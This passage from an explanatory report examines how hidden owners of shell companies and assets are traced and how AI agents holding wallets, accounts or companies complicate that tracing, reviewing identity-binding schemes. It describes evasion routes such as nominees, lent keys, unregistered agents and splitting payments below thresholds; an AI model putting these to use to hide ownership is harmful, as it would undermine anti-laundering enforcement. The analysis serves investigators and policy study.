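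Lying to a bank can be a crime, so this time the researchers set up real companies and described them truthfully, but did not mention the study. The baseline companies were in Australia and New Zealand. Others were in places that a bank should regard as riskier, including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. The researchers again chose at random which company wrote to which bank. Some emails said that the owner would not reveal his identity.

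The banks answered 22.7 per cent of 15,563 emails. About 75 per cent had also ignored a harmless enquiry sent beforehand, so suspicion again explains little of the silence. Pakistani companies and owners who demanded secrecy received more refusals. Otherwise, the company's country made little difference to whether a bank offered an account or what it asked for, and it did not matter whether the company reported business of $500,000 or $30 million. The 116 scholars the researchers surveyed in advance had expected banks to react much more strongly to risk.

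*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing each customer's risk and reward. That would explain why neither had much effect on how banks responded. But a bank's email shows only what it asks for at the start, and some banks may look more closely once they receive a full application.

Research assistants emailed the banks on behalf of companies they did not own. The most useful result for tracing owners is that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say the documents had to be the beneficial owner's. A bank could therefore check a genuine passport, file an accurate copy and still not know who owned the company. The same could happen if an AI agent applied for the account and its principal sent an employee's passport.

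### Do buyers stay away when they must name themselves?

A reporting rule can also deter hidden owners, who may stop buying property through shell companies if they expect the authorities to find them. Researchers can look for this effect in sales records without knowing who the owners are.

In January 2016 FinCEN announced orders covering homes in Manhattan and Miami-Dade that companies bought without a loan. Title insurers, which nearly every buyer uses, had to report the beneficial owners behind purchases above $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami-Dade. Only law enforcement could see the names. FinCEN later expanded the orders to a total of 22 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

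In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) looked for an effect of the orders in records of 39 million property sales. They compared the change in company purchases made without a loan in counties under the orders with the change in similar counties not yet covered. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened between them is due to the orders.

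They found no lasting effect on the number or value of these purchases. Buyers also did not seem to be avoiding the orders. Prices did not cluster just below the thresholds, as they do in New York when buyers want to avoid a property tax. Purchases through trusts, which the orders did not cover, did not increase either.

An earlier study by Hundtofte and Rantala used the same data and reported a fall of about 70 per cent. Collin and colleagues attribute this result to a mistake in identifying which buyers were companies, and say the fall largely disappears once they correct it.

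The orders may have failed to deter buyers because nobody visibly enforced them. By the time of the study, the authorities had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the reports. Criminal purchases may also have been too small a part of the market for a change to show. The researchers think poor enforcement is the likelier explanation, because journalists and FinCEN kept finding suspicious money in these counties.

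Britain's rule had more effect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Parliament quickly passed a law requiring foreign companies that own British property to name their beneficial owners in a public register. Since August 2022, a foreign company that buys property has had to register before it can obtain legal title. Most foreign companies that already owned property had until 31 January 2023 to register.

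*The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compared property purchases by companies from tax havens with purchases by companies from other foreign countries. Purchases from tax havens fell significantly and stayed lower. Existing owners did not rush to sell, and the number of properties held through tax havens fell by about 5 per cent relative to the comparison group. The decline remained when the havens that Russians favour were left out, so sanctions on Russians are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers found no sign that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies.

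Collin and colleagues think Britain's rule worked better than the American orders because its register is public. That may be right, but the rules differed in other ways. A foreign company that ignored the British rule could not become the legal owner of what it bought, whereas the American orders put the duty on insurers. The war had also made London less welcoming to people who wanted to hide their money. The two studies cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

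Deterrence is also weak evidence that owners have become easier to find, because a buyer who stays away from London may hold the same money in another country.

### How many names are missing or false?

The British property register is public, so outsiders can count the gaps in it. Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) covers nearly 100,000 properties that foreign companies own in England and Wales. In 56 per cent of cases, the register names an individual as the beneficial owner. The other 44 per cent fall into four groups:

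| What is missing | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The company has not registered | 8% |
| The company says it has no beneficial owner | 10% |
| The entry names another foreign company | 5% |
| The entry names only a trustee | 21% |

Tax Policy Associates estimates that the properties in these four groups are worth about £190 billion, though its breakdown by group adds up to £163 billion. It describes the valuations as illustrative. Some entries are lawful, since not every company has a beneficial owner, but Tax Policy Associates believes most of the entries it examined break the rules.

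Other counts are broadly similar. LSE's *Offshore Structuring Briefing 2026* (2026) found named owners for 52 per cent of the properties it analysed. This is a real improvement, because before the register existed, a buyer could keep the owner's name out of public records just by using an offshore company.

The share of owning companies that had not registered fell from 9 per cent for purchases made up to 2022 to 1 per cent for purchases in 2025, probably because solicitors and lenders now insist on registration. Over the same period, the share claiming to have no beneficial owner rose from 9 to 19 per cent. Tax Policy Associates suggests that weak enforcement has encouraged false claims. About a third of the filings for 2025 purchases still do not name the person behind the company.

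The rule also seems to be a weaker deterrent when owners can comply with it and stay anonymous, because they then have little reason to sell. Collin and colleagues found that property holdings fell less in jurisdictions where more companies had kept their owners off the register.

None of these counts measures how many of the names are true. If Mary's clerk is listed as the beneficial owner of an offshore company, the entry is still counted in the 56 per cent. The main British companies register has the same problem. Findley and colleagues found one owner listed there as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another as Mr XXXXXX. Nobody checked these entries, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because believable false names go unnoticed.

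To estimate the register's error rate, an auditor would have to choose entries at random and investigate who really controls each company, using bank records and interviews. Britain's new identity checks should remove invented names but not nominees, so the register could look much more accurate than it is.

### Does anyone use the names?

Evidence of how investigators use ownership registers is the hardest to find, because they rarely publish how they identified a suspect. Some individual successes are known, such as the British eel trafficker whom investigators found by looking up his company. These cases show that a register can help, but not how often it does.

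Collin and colleagues note in their study of the American property orders that, by mid-2019, 37 per cent of the purchases reported under the orders involved a person about whom a bank had also filed a suspicious activity report. The orders may have been identifying the right people, but banks file many such reports just to protect themselves, and they tend to report transactions such as large payments by companies. The figure also does not show that an investigator opened a case because of a name that an insurer had supplied.

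FinCEN nevertheless kept renewing the orders. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN renews residential real estate geographic targeting orders* (2025) reports a renewal until 28 February 2026, when a separate rule on residential property was due to replace them.

### How FATF rates countries

FATF's evaluations are the main official attempt to judge whether countries' systems work. Allred and colleagues collected FATF's older ratings, which mainly covered countries' laws. Only 6 of 160 countries fully complied with the recommendation that authorities must be able to find companies' beneficial owners, while 20 largely complied, 85 partially complied and 49 did not comply. No country fully met the recommendations on customer checks by banks or by formation agents.

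These ratings poorly predicted what formation agents did. The rating for finding companies' owners explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in agents' behaviour, and the ratings for customer checks explained almost none. One reason is that 84 per cent of countries received one of the two lowest grades for finding owners, so those grades varied little. But the weak relationship also means that a government could improve its grade by passing a law that its formation agents ignored.

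FATF changed its method after 2012 and now rates separately whether a country has the right laws and whether they work in practice. FATF itself has admitted that the results for companies have been poor. Findley and colleagues quote a 2019 remark by David Lewis, FATF's executive secretary at the time of the earlier evaluations, that there was "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures FATF expects banks to take.

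The round of evaluations that FATF began in late 2025 has three-year deadlines and puts more emphasis on results. But a government could still satisfy assessors that it has a register without knowing how many of the names in it are correct. Test purchases and random audits would give assessors better evidence, and the first Global Shell Games experiment suggests that a small team could make the test purchases by email.

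## What can an AI agent hold, and in whose name?

An investigator who starts from a company register or a bank's files has a named holder to work from. An AI agent cannot be that holder. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of technical standards and of regulation in five jurisdictions, describes AI agents as having "no legal personhood". An agent's identity comes from the person or organisation that authorised it. Money described as an agent's therefore belongs in law to somebody else. The records may name that owner, may name a nominee or shell company instead, or may give no name at all.

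Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction has settled who is liable when an autonomous agent exceeds its instructions. If Mary asks an agent to buy a printer and it buys crypto-assets instead, she may deny that they are hers, but her card statement still shows that she paid for them.

There are five main ways to give an agent the use of something valuable:

| What the agent uses | Who opens it | Whose identity somebody checks | What links the agent to a person | Who can freeze it |
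|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account or card | A person or company | The customer's and, for most companies, the beneficial owner's | The bank's customer file | The bank or card issuer |
| Wallet at a crypto exchange | A person or company | The same, where the country enforces its rules | The exchange's customer file | The exchange |
| Self-custodied wallet | Anyone, including the agent | Nobody's | Nothing, unless the user leaves a trace elsewhere | Nobody, except the issuer of some coins |
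| Prepaid computing or model account | Usually a person or company | Whatever the provider chooses to check | Billing details and usage logs | The provider |
| Company that the agent runs | A founder or formation agent | Depends on the country | The company's filings and bank file, which need not mention the agent | A court, or the bank for money in an account |

### Accounts with a bank or an exchange

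Bank accounts are the easiest of these to trace. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software cannot become a bank customer on its own. Somebody has to open the account and pass the bank's checks. Mary does this and then gives her agent a password or a card number. The bank's file names Mary, or her shell company and its declared owner, and may contain nothing about the agent.

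Leaving the agent out of an account's file does little harm if the file is otherwise accurate. It matters more if one agent operates accounts for 40 shell companies, each with a different nominee. All 40 files can look complete even though none records that the same agent operates every account. A bank can still freeze any account it has reason to suspect, regardless of who or what is giving the instructions.

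A wallet at an exchange works similarly, because the exchange keeps the cryptographic keys and the customer has a balance on its books. Under FATF's "travel rule", an exchange must also send the names of the payer and recipient with a transfer. In a survey by FATF (2026), 83 per cent of jurisdictions had passed a law requiring this, but almost half of those had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it. FATF also describes offshore exchanges that pose as ordinary retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then pass other people's transactions through those accounts. The licensed exchange then has no record of the people whose money it is handling.

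Some firms offer wallets specifically for agents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a firm often holds the keys for all its users' agents and tops up their wallets from a single treasury. On the blockchain, a thousand customers with one agent each can therefore look like one customer with a thousand agents. An investigator needs the firm's customer records to tell them apart.

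### Self-custodied wallets

Self-custodied wallets, which FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) calls "unhosted", have no provider that could check who is using them. A program can create one by generating a long secret number, the private key, and deriving an address from it. This takes a fraction of a second and needs nobody's permission. The blockchain shows every payment to and from the address, but not who has the key.

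The closest thing in company law to a self-custodied wallet is the bearer share. Mary can hand over a wallet by handing over its key, and no transfer will appear on the blockchain. A key is even harder to trace than a paper share certificate, because several people and agents can have copies at once. FATF's ban on new bearer shares has no equivalent for these wallets.

FATF calls a transfer "peer-to-peer" when no exchange or other gatekeeper takes part, such as a transfer directly between two self-custodied wallets. The duty to report suspicious transactions falls on gatekeepers, so nobody has to report a suspicious peer-to-peer transfer. In FATF's July 2026 survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated these transfers as high risk, five as medium and three as low. The ratings are officials' judgments, and few officials have much data to base them on. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected figures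 on such transfers, and when FATF tried to estimate the size of the market, the companies' data varied too much to give a definitive answer.

Authorities can sometimes get money in a self-custodied wallet frozen. Much of this money is in stablecoins, crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Many stablecoins have a central issuer that can block an address when the authorities ask. The issuer needs only the address, so it can freeze the money before anyone has identified the owner. The freeze gives an owner who wants the money back a reason to come forward.

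FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in one of the group's wallets, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. An agent could also exchange a stablecoin for an asset that has no issuer to freeze it, using decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain do the work of an exchange. Gong expects agents to trade with one another in DeFi before regulated finance, because a program with a wallet can already use DeFi without opening an account. Of the 142 jurisdictions that told FATF about their DeFi rules, only two had licensed or registered a DeFi service.

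An agent must still run on a machine, and if it signs its own payments, it needs access to the key. Investigators who find the machine may therefore find the key too.

### Computing accounts and companies

A prepaid account with a cloud or AI company holds credit that an agent can spend on computing power or model calls. FATF's standards do not treat these companies as gatekeepers, so the companies generally decide what to ask a customer. A payment card used to fund the account at least leads back to a bank that has checked somebody's identity. The company can also suspend the account, and its logs may record what the agent did.

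Software usually accesses such an account with an API key, a kind of password. Anyone who has the key can spend the credit, so Mary can pass the account to somebody else without changing the name on it, much as she could sell a flat by selling the company that owns it. Otsuka and colleagues report that many organisations run several agents on shared keys. The provider's logs then identify the account but may not show which agent used it.

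Some sellers no longer require an account. Dune, a blockchain data company, lets agents pay for each query without one. If a seller of computing power did the same, it would have no customer file to give an investigator and no balance to freeze. An investigator would also have no computing provider to ask for records if the user ran an agent on their own hardware. FATF warns that criminals may do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, to avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

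If an agent runs a company, the company owns the bank balance and other property, and the agent is like a manager who has the passwords. Britain requires at least one human director, while most American states do not ask for the owner's name. Neither Britain nor these states ask whether software makes the company's decisions. The usual tests of control still apply to whoever directs the agent, but they are much harder to apply if no human does.

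### How agents pay in late 2026

Payment companies are building systems for AI agents on both cards and crypto-assets. The card systems are mostly designed to prove that a customer authorised a purchase.

Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* does this with "mandates", digital documents whose signatures reveal any later change. Suppose Mary wants an agent to buy a printer for up to $300 while she sleeps. She signs an open checkout mandate, which states what the agent may buy, and an open payment mandate, which sets the budget and the card. When the agent finds a printer, closed versions of both mandates fix the item and the price. The shop receives the checkout mandate, and the payment mandate goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the firm that holds Mary's card details.

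Mastercard has developed a companion system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure login, is using both systems as the basis for common specifications. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, says Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by the user's own device, and shows each party only the details it needs.

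These records could be very useful to an investigator because they connect a purchase to a key and to the instructions behind it. But they were built to settle disputes about consent, not to identify beneficial owners. If Mary's clerk signs the mandates on his own phone and pays with his own card, every signature is valid and the records identify only the clerk, even if he is buying for Mary.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop can tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The agent attaches a digital signature to its request, and the shop checks it with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from an agent Visa has approved and that nobody altered it on the way. To find the person behind the purchase, an investigator would still normally go to the bank that issued the card. Visa also has a wallet for agents, Visa CLI,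 according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

The x402 protocol, which Coinbase created, can work without a bank or a customer account. When an agent requests a web page or data, the seller's server replies with a price and the web status code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The signature proves that someone or something with the wallet's key approved the payment, but it contains no name.

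In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to manage x402, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard and Google. The protocol can also carry card payments, which would be traceable to a bank. On the blockchains, almost all the money moves in the stablecoin USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can block an address, so x402 payments are less anonymous in practice than cash. Ling and colleagues identified only 30 facilitators on Base, the blockchain they studied most closely, and one of them dominated. A regulator who wanted payers' identities checked would have few firms to approach, though payers could respond by bypassing the facilitators and sending money directly.

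### How much do agents actually spend?

AI agents spend very little so far. In September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said people were using AI to shop but not yet to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

Estimates for x402 vary widely. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025, worth $52.7 million. After Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of this appeared to come from AI agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over about 16 months. The range is wide because a simple script and an AI agent leave identical records. Hodge's tests rely on variation in the amounts each payer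 sends, so they may miss agents that repeatedly buy the same service at a fixed price.

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. In 21 per cent, the money returned to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group. Another 64 per cent were between wallets with signs of a link, such as a shared source of funds, though some of these wallets may belong to separate customers of the same wallet firm. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a seller the researchers could name. Because facilitators pay the network fees, anyone who wants x402 to look popular can generate millions of payments at almost no cost.

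Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far larger total for August alone because it counts every payment of the same technical form. Nearly all the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and Bitquery attributes almost none of it to AI agents. In Ling and colleagues' data, counting every payment of this form on Base, instead of only those through known facilitators, also raises the total, from $44 million to $772 million.

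Nobody could yet hide a large sum in payments this small without standing out. But Hodge points out that the payments fall below nearly every threshold that triggers a financial firm's controls, while being far more numerous than the human payments those controls were designed for. If agents come to handle larger sums, an owner could split them into similarly small payments.

### How does an agent compare with a shell company?

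| | Shell company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A filing fee, often a formation agent's fee and yearly charges | The computing power it uses |
| Time to create | Hours to weeks, or no wait for a shelf company | Seconds for another copy |
| Lifespan | Until somebody dissolves it or the registrar removes it | Often a single task or session |
| Number | Each needs its own registration | Thousands of copies can run at once |
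| Paperwork | A registration date, an address, usually directors and regular filings | Logs, if somebody keeps them |
| Can it own property? | Yes | No |

Agents are better suited than companies to hiding people in most respects. An agent may finish its work and disappear before anyone becomes suspicious, whereas a dissolved company usually leaves an entry in a register. No public register counts the copies of an agent, though Otsuka and colleagues note that the same configuration can run as thousands of copies at once.

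But Mary cannot put a flat in an agent's name. She still needs a company, a trust or another person to hold it, and that holder must pass whatever checks the country makes. AI agents could, however, do much of the work of running the companies. Someone with 300 shell companies has to answer the banks' letters, file the annual returns and move the money, and until now that has meant paying staff or formation agents who might one day talk to the police or leak the files. An AI agent could also leave better evidence than a clerk, who may forget Mary's instructions or lie about them, because its logs may contain them word for word. The value of those logs to investigators depends largely on whether anyone other than Mary has a copy.

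Mary does not need a company to hold crypto-assets. An agent with a self-custodied wallet can receive, keep and spend them without any record of a legal owner.

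## How could an AI agent be tied to a responsible person?

A payment from a self-custodied wallet shows only that the sender had the right key. Researchers, software vendors and Chinese government bodies have designed ways to link each AI agent to a named person or company before it acts. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding and compare it to a car's number plate, which can be traced through a registry to a driver.

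### What identity binding involves

Identity binding means authenticating the legal identity of a person or company, then linking it to an agent instance or to particular actions the instance takes. For example, if Mary's agent phones a supplier over the internet, the phone service could tag the call with her identity. The police would then know where to start investigating if the call turned out to be a scam. An agent can be linked to several parties at once, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and an insurer that has agreed to take responsibility for some of its actions.

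Linking every mouse click is probably not feasible, so Chan and colleagues ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. For tracing assets, the most important actions are payments and account openings.

They leave open who should check the identity. Some existing logins establish identity better than others. A bank has seen its customer's passport, while many websites have only a username, and two agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system. National digital wallets might provide the missing checks, as might the single sign-on that lets people use a Google account on other companies' websites.

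A careless commercial certifier could be worse than no certifier. TrustARC sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking their policies, and a 2009 study that Chan and colleagues cite found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A firm that sold agent identities would have the same financial reason to be lenient with its customers.

A trusted intermediary could privately hold the names of the people responsible for agents and release them when necessary, much as an internet provider identifies a subscriber in a criminal investigation. If a name were attached to an agent's messages instead, every recipient could read it and someone could remove it along the way. Who may ask the intermediary for a name, and on what grounds, is another open question. A leak could expose whistleblowers and other people with good reason to stay anonymous, so Chan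 and colleagues accept that binding agents to people will not suit every use.

An investigator who suspects that many agents serve one person also needs identifiers that work across services, because a login token from one website doesn't identify the agent on another. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs that would stay with an instance across services and could link it to any sub-agents it started.

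### Know Your Agent

Banks call their customer checks "know your customer". Know Your Agent extends them to software that acts for a customer. Gong divides it into five checks, most of which have a rough equivalent in banking:

| Check | What a firm asks about an agent | Closest check on a bank customer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates it, and which legal person ultimately stands behind it? | Who is the customer, and who is the beneficial owner? |
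| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | None |
| Authority | Which accounts and keys may it use, and up to what limits? | Who may sign for the account? |
| Provenance | Which instruction, data and software led to this payment? | What is this payment for? |
| Recourse | Who can stop it, dispute what it did or put things right? | Who can freeze the account or reverse a payment? |

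Capability and authority are separate checks because an agent may be able to trade shares without being authorised to. The checks must also continue after the agent starts work because, unlike a bank's customer, who stays the same person, an agent can have its model or tools changed by its operator at any time.

Provenance is the most promising check for finding a controller because it requires the logs that may contain the owner's instructions. Gong notes that no common format for this evidence has emerged, and someone other than the owner would still need a copy.

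Wallet providers can build some limits into the wallet itself, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients. These limits still apply if the agent malfunctions, but they do not reveal whom it works for.

Vendors already sell checks of this kind. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors that register every agent in a business and link it to a verified person or organisation. Other vendors publish an agent's owner and reputation so that strangers can decide whether to trust it. In either case, the link is only as reliable as the vendor's checks. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, lets people list agents in public registries, but research cited by Gong found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent. Company registers that accepted almost any filing had a similar problem.

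### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. They also intend it to help tell one AI agent from another, but its main advantage for tracing assets is that its owners would have to be identifiable people.

An A-corp's founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. A buyer who did not record the purchase would not own the A-corp, so buyers would have this reason to register, unlike owners of ordinary companies.

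Each A-corp would have a number and a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. The owner would give the private key to an AI manager, which could then do anything the A-corp may lawfully do. The manager could also issue and revoke tokens, which are signed permissions that let sub-agents and other A-corps act within limits on time, amount or purpose.

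A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. The law would treat every properly signed action as the A-corp's own and ignore unsigned ones. An A-corp could not avoid liability by showing that a sub-agent acted outside its job, as an employer sometimes can with an employee.

Suppose that Mary owns A-corp 47291, and its manager wants a sub-agent to buy office supplies.

1. The manager signs a token that lets the sub-agent buy office supplies for up to $100 until Friday.
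2. The sub-agent finds toner for $80 and sends the shop a signed order with the token attached.
3. The shop's software looks up A-corp 47291 in the registry and uses its public key to confirm that the master key signed the token. It also checks that the token covers this purchase. The A-corp's bank makes the same checks and pays.
4. The sub-agent next tries to order a printer for $140. Its signature is valid, but the price is above the cap, so the shop's software rejects the order.
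5. A year later, the police suspect that the toner shop is a front for laundering money. The signature on the $80 order leads them to the token, the token to the master key, and the key to A-corp 47291. The registry names Mary as its owner.

If the sub-agent had passed a smaller token to a helper, the police would have one more signature to follow. They would not need Mary's cooperation, because the shop and the bank would have their own copies of the signed order. They could reach her even if the sub-agent had stopped running minutes after the sale.

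The $100 cap limits each purchase but does not by itself limit the total. The sub-agent could show the same token to several shops within a minute, and each would see an order below $100. To limit the total, somebody, probably the A-corp's bank, would have to add up the orders. With 300 sub-agents, each with one such token, Mary could spend $30,000 without any payment exceeding $100. Splitting the money would not hide her, though, because all 300 payments would lead to the same A-corp.

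She might therefore form 300 A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That is a good reason to expect restraint from an honest business, but not from someone trying to hide. If all 300 A-corps were in Mary's name, investigators could still find them together in a registry searchable by owner. Luxembourg's ownership register originally lacked such a search.

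It is less clear who could look up the owner. The comparison with land records suggests a public list, but Arbel and colleagues also compare an A-corp's credentials to a credit card. A shop can accept a card without learning who the customer is, though legal process can later compel the bank to identify them. In the European Union, the recent court rulings would probably prevent a fully public list.

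Finding Mary would not make her liable for everything her agents did. A-corp owners would normally risk only their stake in the business, although courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud.

### China's split identity system

An A-corp registry would put the agent's key and the owner's name in one place. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe divides them between two government agencies, so neither agency can identify an agent's principal on its own. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding.

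To register, Mary proves her identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly with a face scan. The ministry sends the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number and confirmation that she is a real person, but not her name. The center records the number with the public key of each agent she adds. When one of her agents uses a service that requires accountability, it presents fresh proof that it is tied to a verified person. The service keeps this proof but doesn't learn who she is.

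Identifying the person behind an agent takes two steps. A legal authority first orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a name. A thief who broke into only one agency's records could not link agents to names.

This protects Mary from businesses much better than from the state. The separation depends on law and organisation, so no technical barrier stops a government that can give orders to both agencies. Neither agency tells her when somebody identifies her, and no single body can check the records of a whole trace. He and colleagues concede that abuse would be harder under a cryptographic scheme that required several key holders to cooperate to recover a name. They do not judge whether Chinese courts would restrain the authorities. Their independence is limited because the lead author's company helped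 build the system and part-owns its operator, and the other authors work for public bodies involved in it.

The most useful feature for tracing assets, which they list as a privacy risk, is that all of Mary's agents have the same reference number. This lets the State Information Center see that 300 agents belong to one person before anyone knows her name. Most services could not work this out from the proofs they receive. The exception is sub-agents that share their parent's key, which services can link to one another, though they cannot tell which one acted.

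A company can also register agents, and the system then checks the company against official business records. The trace ends at the company, so if it is a shell company, the investigator still has to follow its ownership chain. Foreign companies and agents are harder to trace because no agreement yet obliges countries to recognise each other's agent identities.

A person defrauded by an anonymous agent cannot look up its principal and must persuade the authorities to start a trace. Businesses also cannot keep out a person whose name they never learn, because that person can return with a new agent. The State Information Center can use the reference number to block all of a person's agents, but only if an authorised government agency formally requests it.

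### What is in use

| Scheme | Who holds the person's name | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding through an intermediary | An intermediary that nobody has yet chosen | Proposal |
| Know Your Agent | The firm or vendor that makes the checks | On sale, without a common standard |
| Algorithmic corporation | A public registry | Proposal; the registry does not exist |
| Split-knowledge binding | China's Ministry of Public Security | Built, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |

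The paper on split-knowledge binding predates the planned launch, so it has no figures on how many people use the system or how often the authorities unmask someone. The technology for an A-corp registry is well established. Web browsers already use a similar system of keys and certificates to check websites' identities billions of times a day. The law and an institution to run the registry are still missing.

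China has a separate scheme of identity codes for agents. On 26 June, its standards agency announced seven documents on how agents should identify themselves and work together, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a briefing for European businesses. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the aim is a single identity system for all agents. The documents are only guidance so far, but SESEC says the agency plans to make the code mandatory after trials.

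Chinese officials had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in important industries by late July, according to Yicai's news report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). CAICT, a state-backed research institute, has opened its agent identity network to outside users, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. A code distinguishes one agent from another, but it helps to find the agent's principal only if someone verified the principal's identity before the code was issued.

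*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

### When the agent is not registered

Each of these schemes covers only the agents that take part in it. An unregistered agent with a self-custodied wallet can still pay anyone who does not ask for credentials. He and colleagues describe linking an agent to a person as voluntary under Chinese law. Services that demand proof will reject Mary's unregistered agent, but others can accept it. Know Your Agent likewise applies only where a firm chooses to make the checks.

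An A-corp would give agents a stronger reason to register, because the law would recognise a contract or a transfer of A-corp property only if it carried a valid signature. But a seller who receives stablecoins immediately may not need an enforceable contract. Arbel and colleagues observe that some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, because the trade is illegal or because questions would drive customers away. They conclude that registration would eventually have to be compulsory.

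Even a firm that wants to check for an agent ID may not know when to do so. Chan and colleagues point out that a website used by both agents and ordinary software cannot easily demand an agent ID from every visitor, since ordinary programs have none. An agent that logs in through a browser with a person's password may look like that person.

### When somebody steals or borrows a key

To check a signature, software runs a calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. The result shows whether the signer used the matching private key and whether the message has changed since, but it doesn't identify the signer. Anyone who copies the private key can produce equally valid signatures, so if a thief takes over Mary's agent, the trace will still lead to Mary.

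The usual remedy for a stolen key is to cancel it. In the Chinese system, services that require proof check it on every call, so a cancellation takes effect at the next call. An A-corp's manager could revoke one stolen token and leave the others working. A thief with a $100 token could also do much less damage than a thief with the master key, who could issue new tokens that shops and banks would accept as genuine.

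Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a scheme that checks the key, records a fingerprint of the agent's model, and compares the agent's behaviour with that fingerprint over time. This might expose a thief who used the stolen key with different software. It would not help if the thief kept the same software and gave the agent new instructions.

Lending a key is harder to detect, because nobody has a reason to report it. Suppose a student registers an agent and lets Mary use its key for a monthly fee. The signatures are valid, the student does not cancel the key, and the money belongs to Mary. If the police ask, the student can say somebody must have stolen the key. Ramil and colleagues' scheme is meant to prevent such denials, among other threats, by having a human sign a time-limited grant of authority to the agent. The student's signature would make it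 hard to deny owning the agent, but it would not show who had been giving the agent orders.

### When the registered person is a nominee

Mary could avoid sharing keys by paying her clerk to register. In the Chinese system, the clerk passes the face scan honestly, and the trace works as designed but leads to the clerk instead of Mary. He et al. acknowledge this weakness and expect people to buy and sell verified identities, as they have under other real-name rules. They also note that the ministry checks each person only once, so the clerk could add any number of agents without another scan.

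An A-corp may suit a nominee better than an ordinary company does. The clerk would appear in the registry as the owner, but the AI manager would hold the master key and do the work. Once the clerk had registered the A-corp, Mary could instruct the manager herself without ever having the key. The clerk might know almost nothing about the business, whereas a nominee director of an ordinary company usually has papers to sign and may see enough to become a useful witness.

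Know Your Agent at least addresses the right question, because its identity check is meant to establish who is ultimately behind the agent. But a firm that relies on a form will receive the clerk's name. The provenance check is more likely to identify Mary, since a log of instructions might contain her messages. She could defeat it by sending them through an account that does not identify her.

Nominees receive little attention in some work on agent governance. Reid and colleagues, for instance, explicitly leave out failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. This exclusion is reasonable in guidance for organisations that intend to comply, but hidden owners usually have no such intention.

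In all these schemes, cryptography can show that a particular key signed a payment, and a register can show whose name that key is registered to. Investigators must use evidence such as messages, bank records and testimony to determine whether that person gives the orders.

As with a company register, the clerk's name is still useful because the police can question the clerk. Mary could register 300 agents through a single clerk, but they would all share one registered owner, and the clerk's confession could expose all 300 as hers.

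## Can common control of many accounts be found when nobody declares it?

If Mary registers none of her agents, or registers each one through a different clerk, no declared identity connects them, so investigators have to infer common control. Common control means that one controller directs several accounts, companies or agents.

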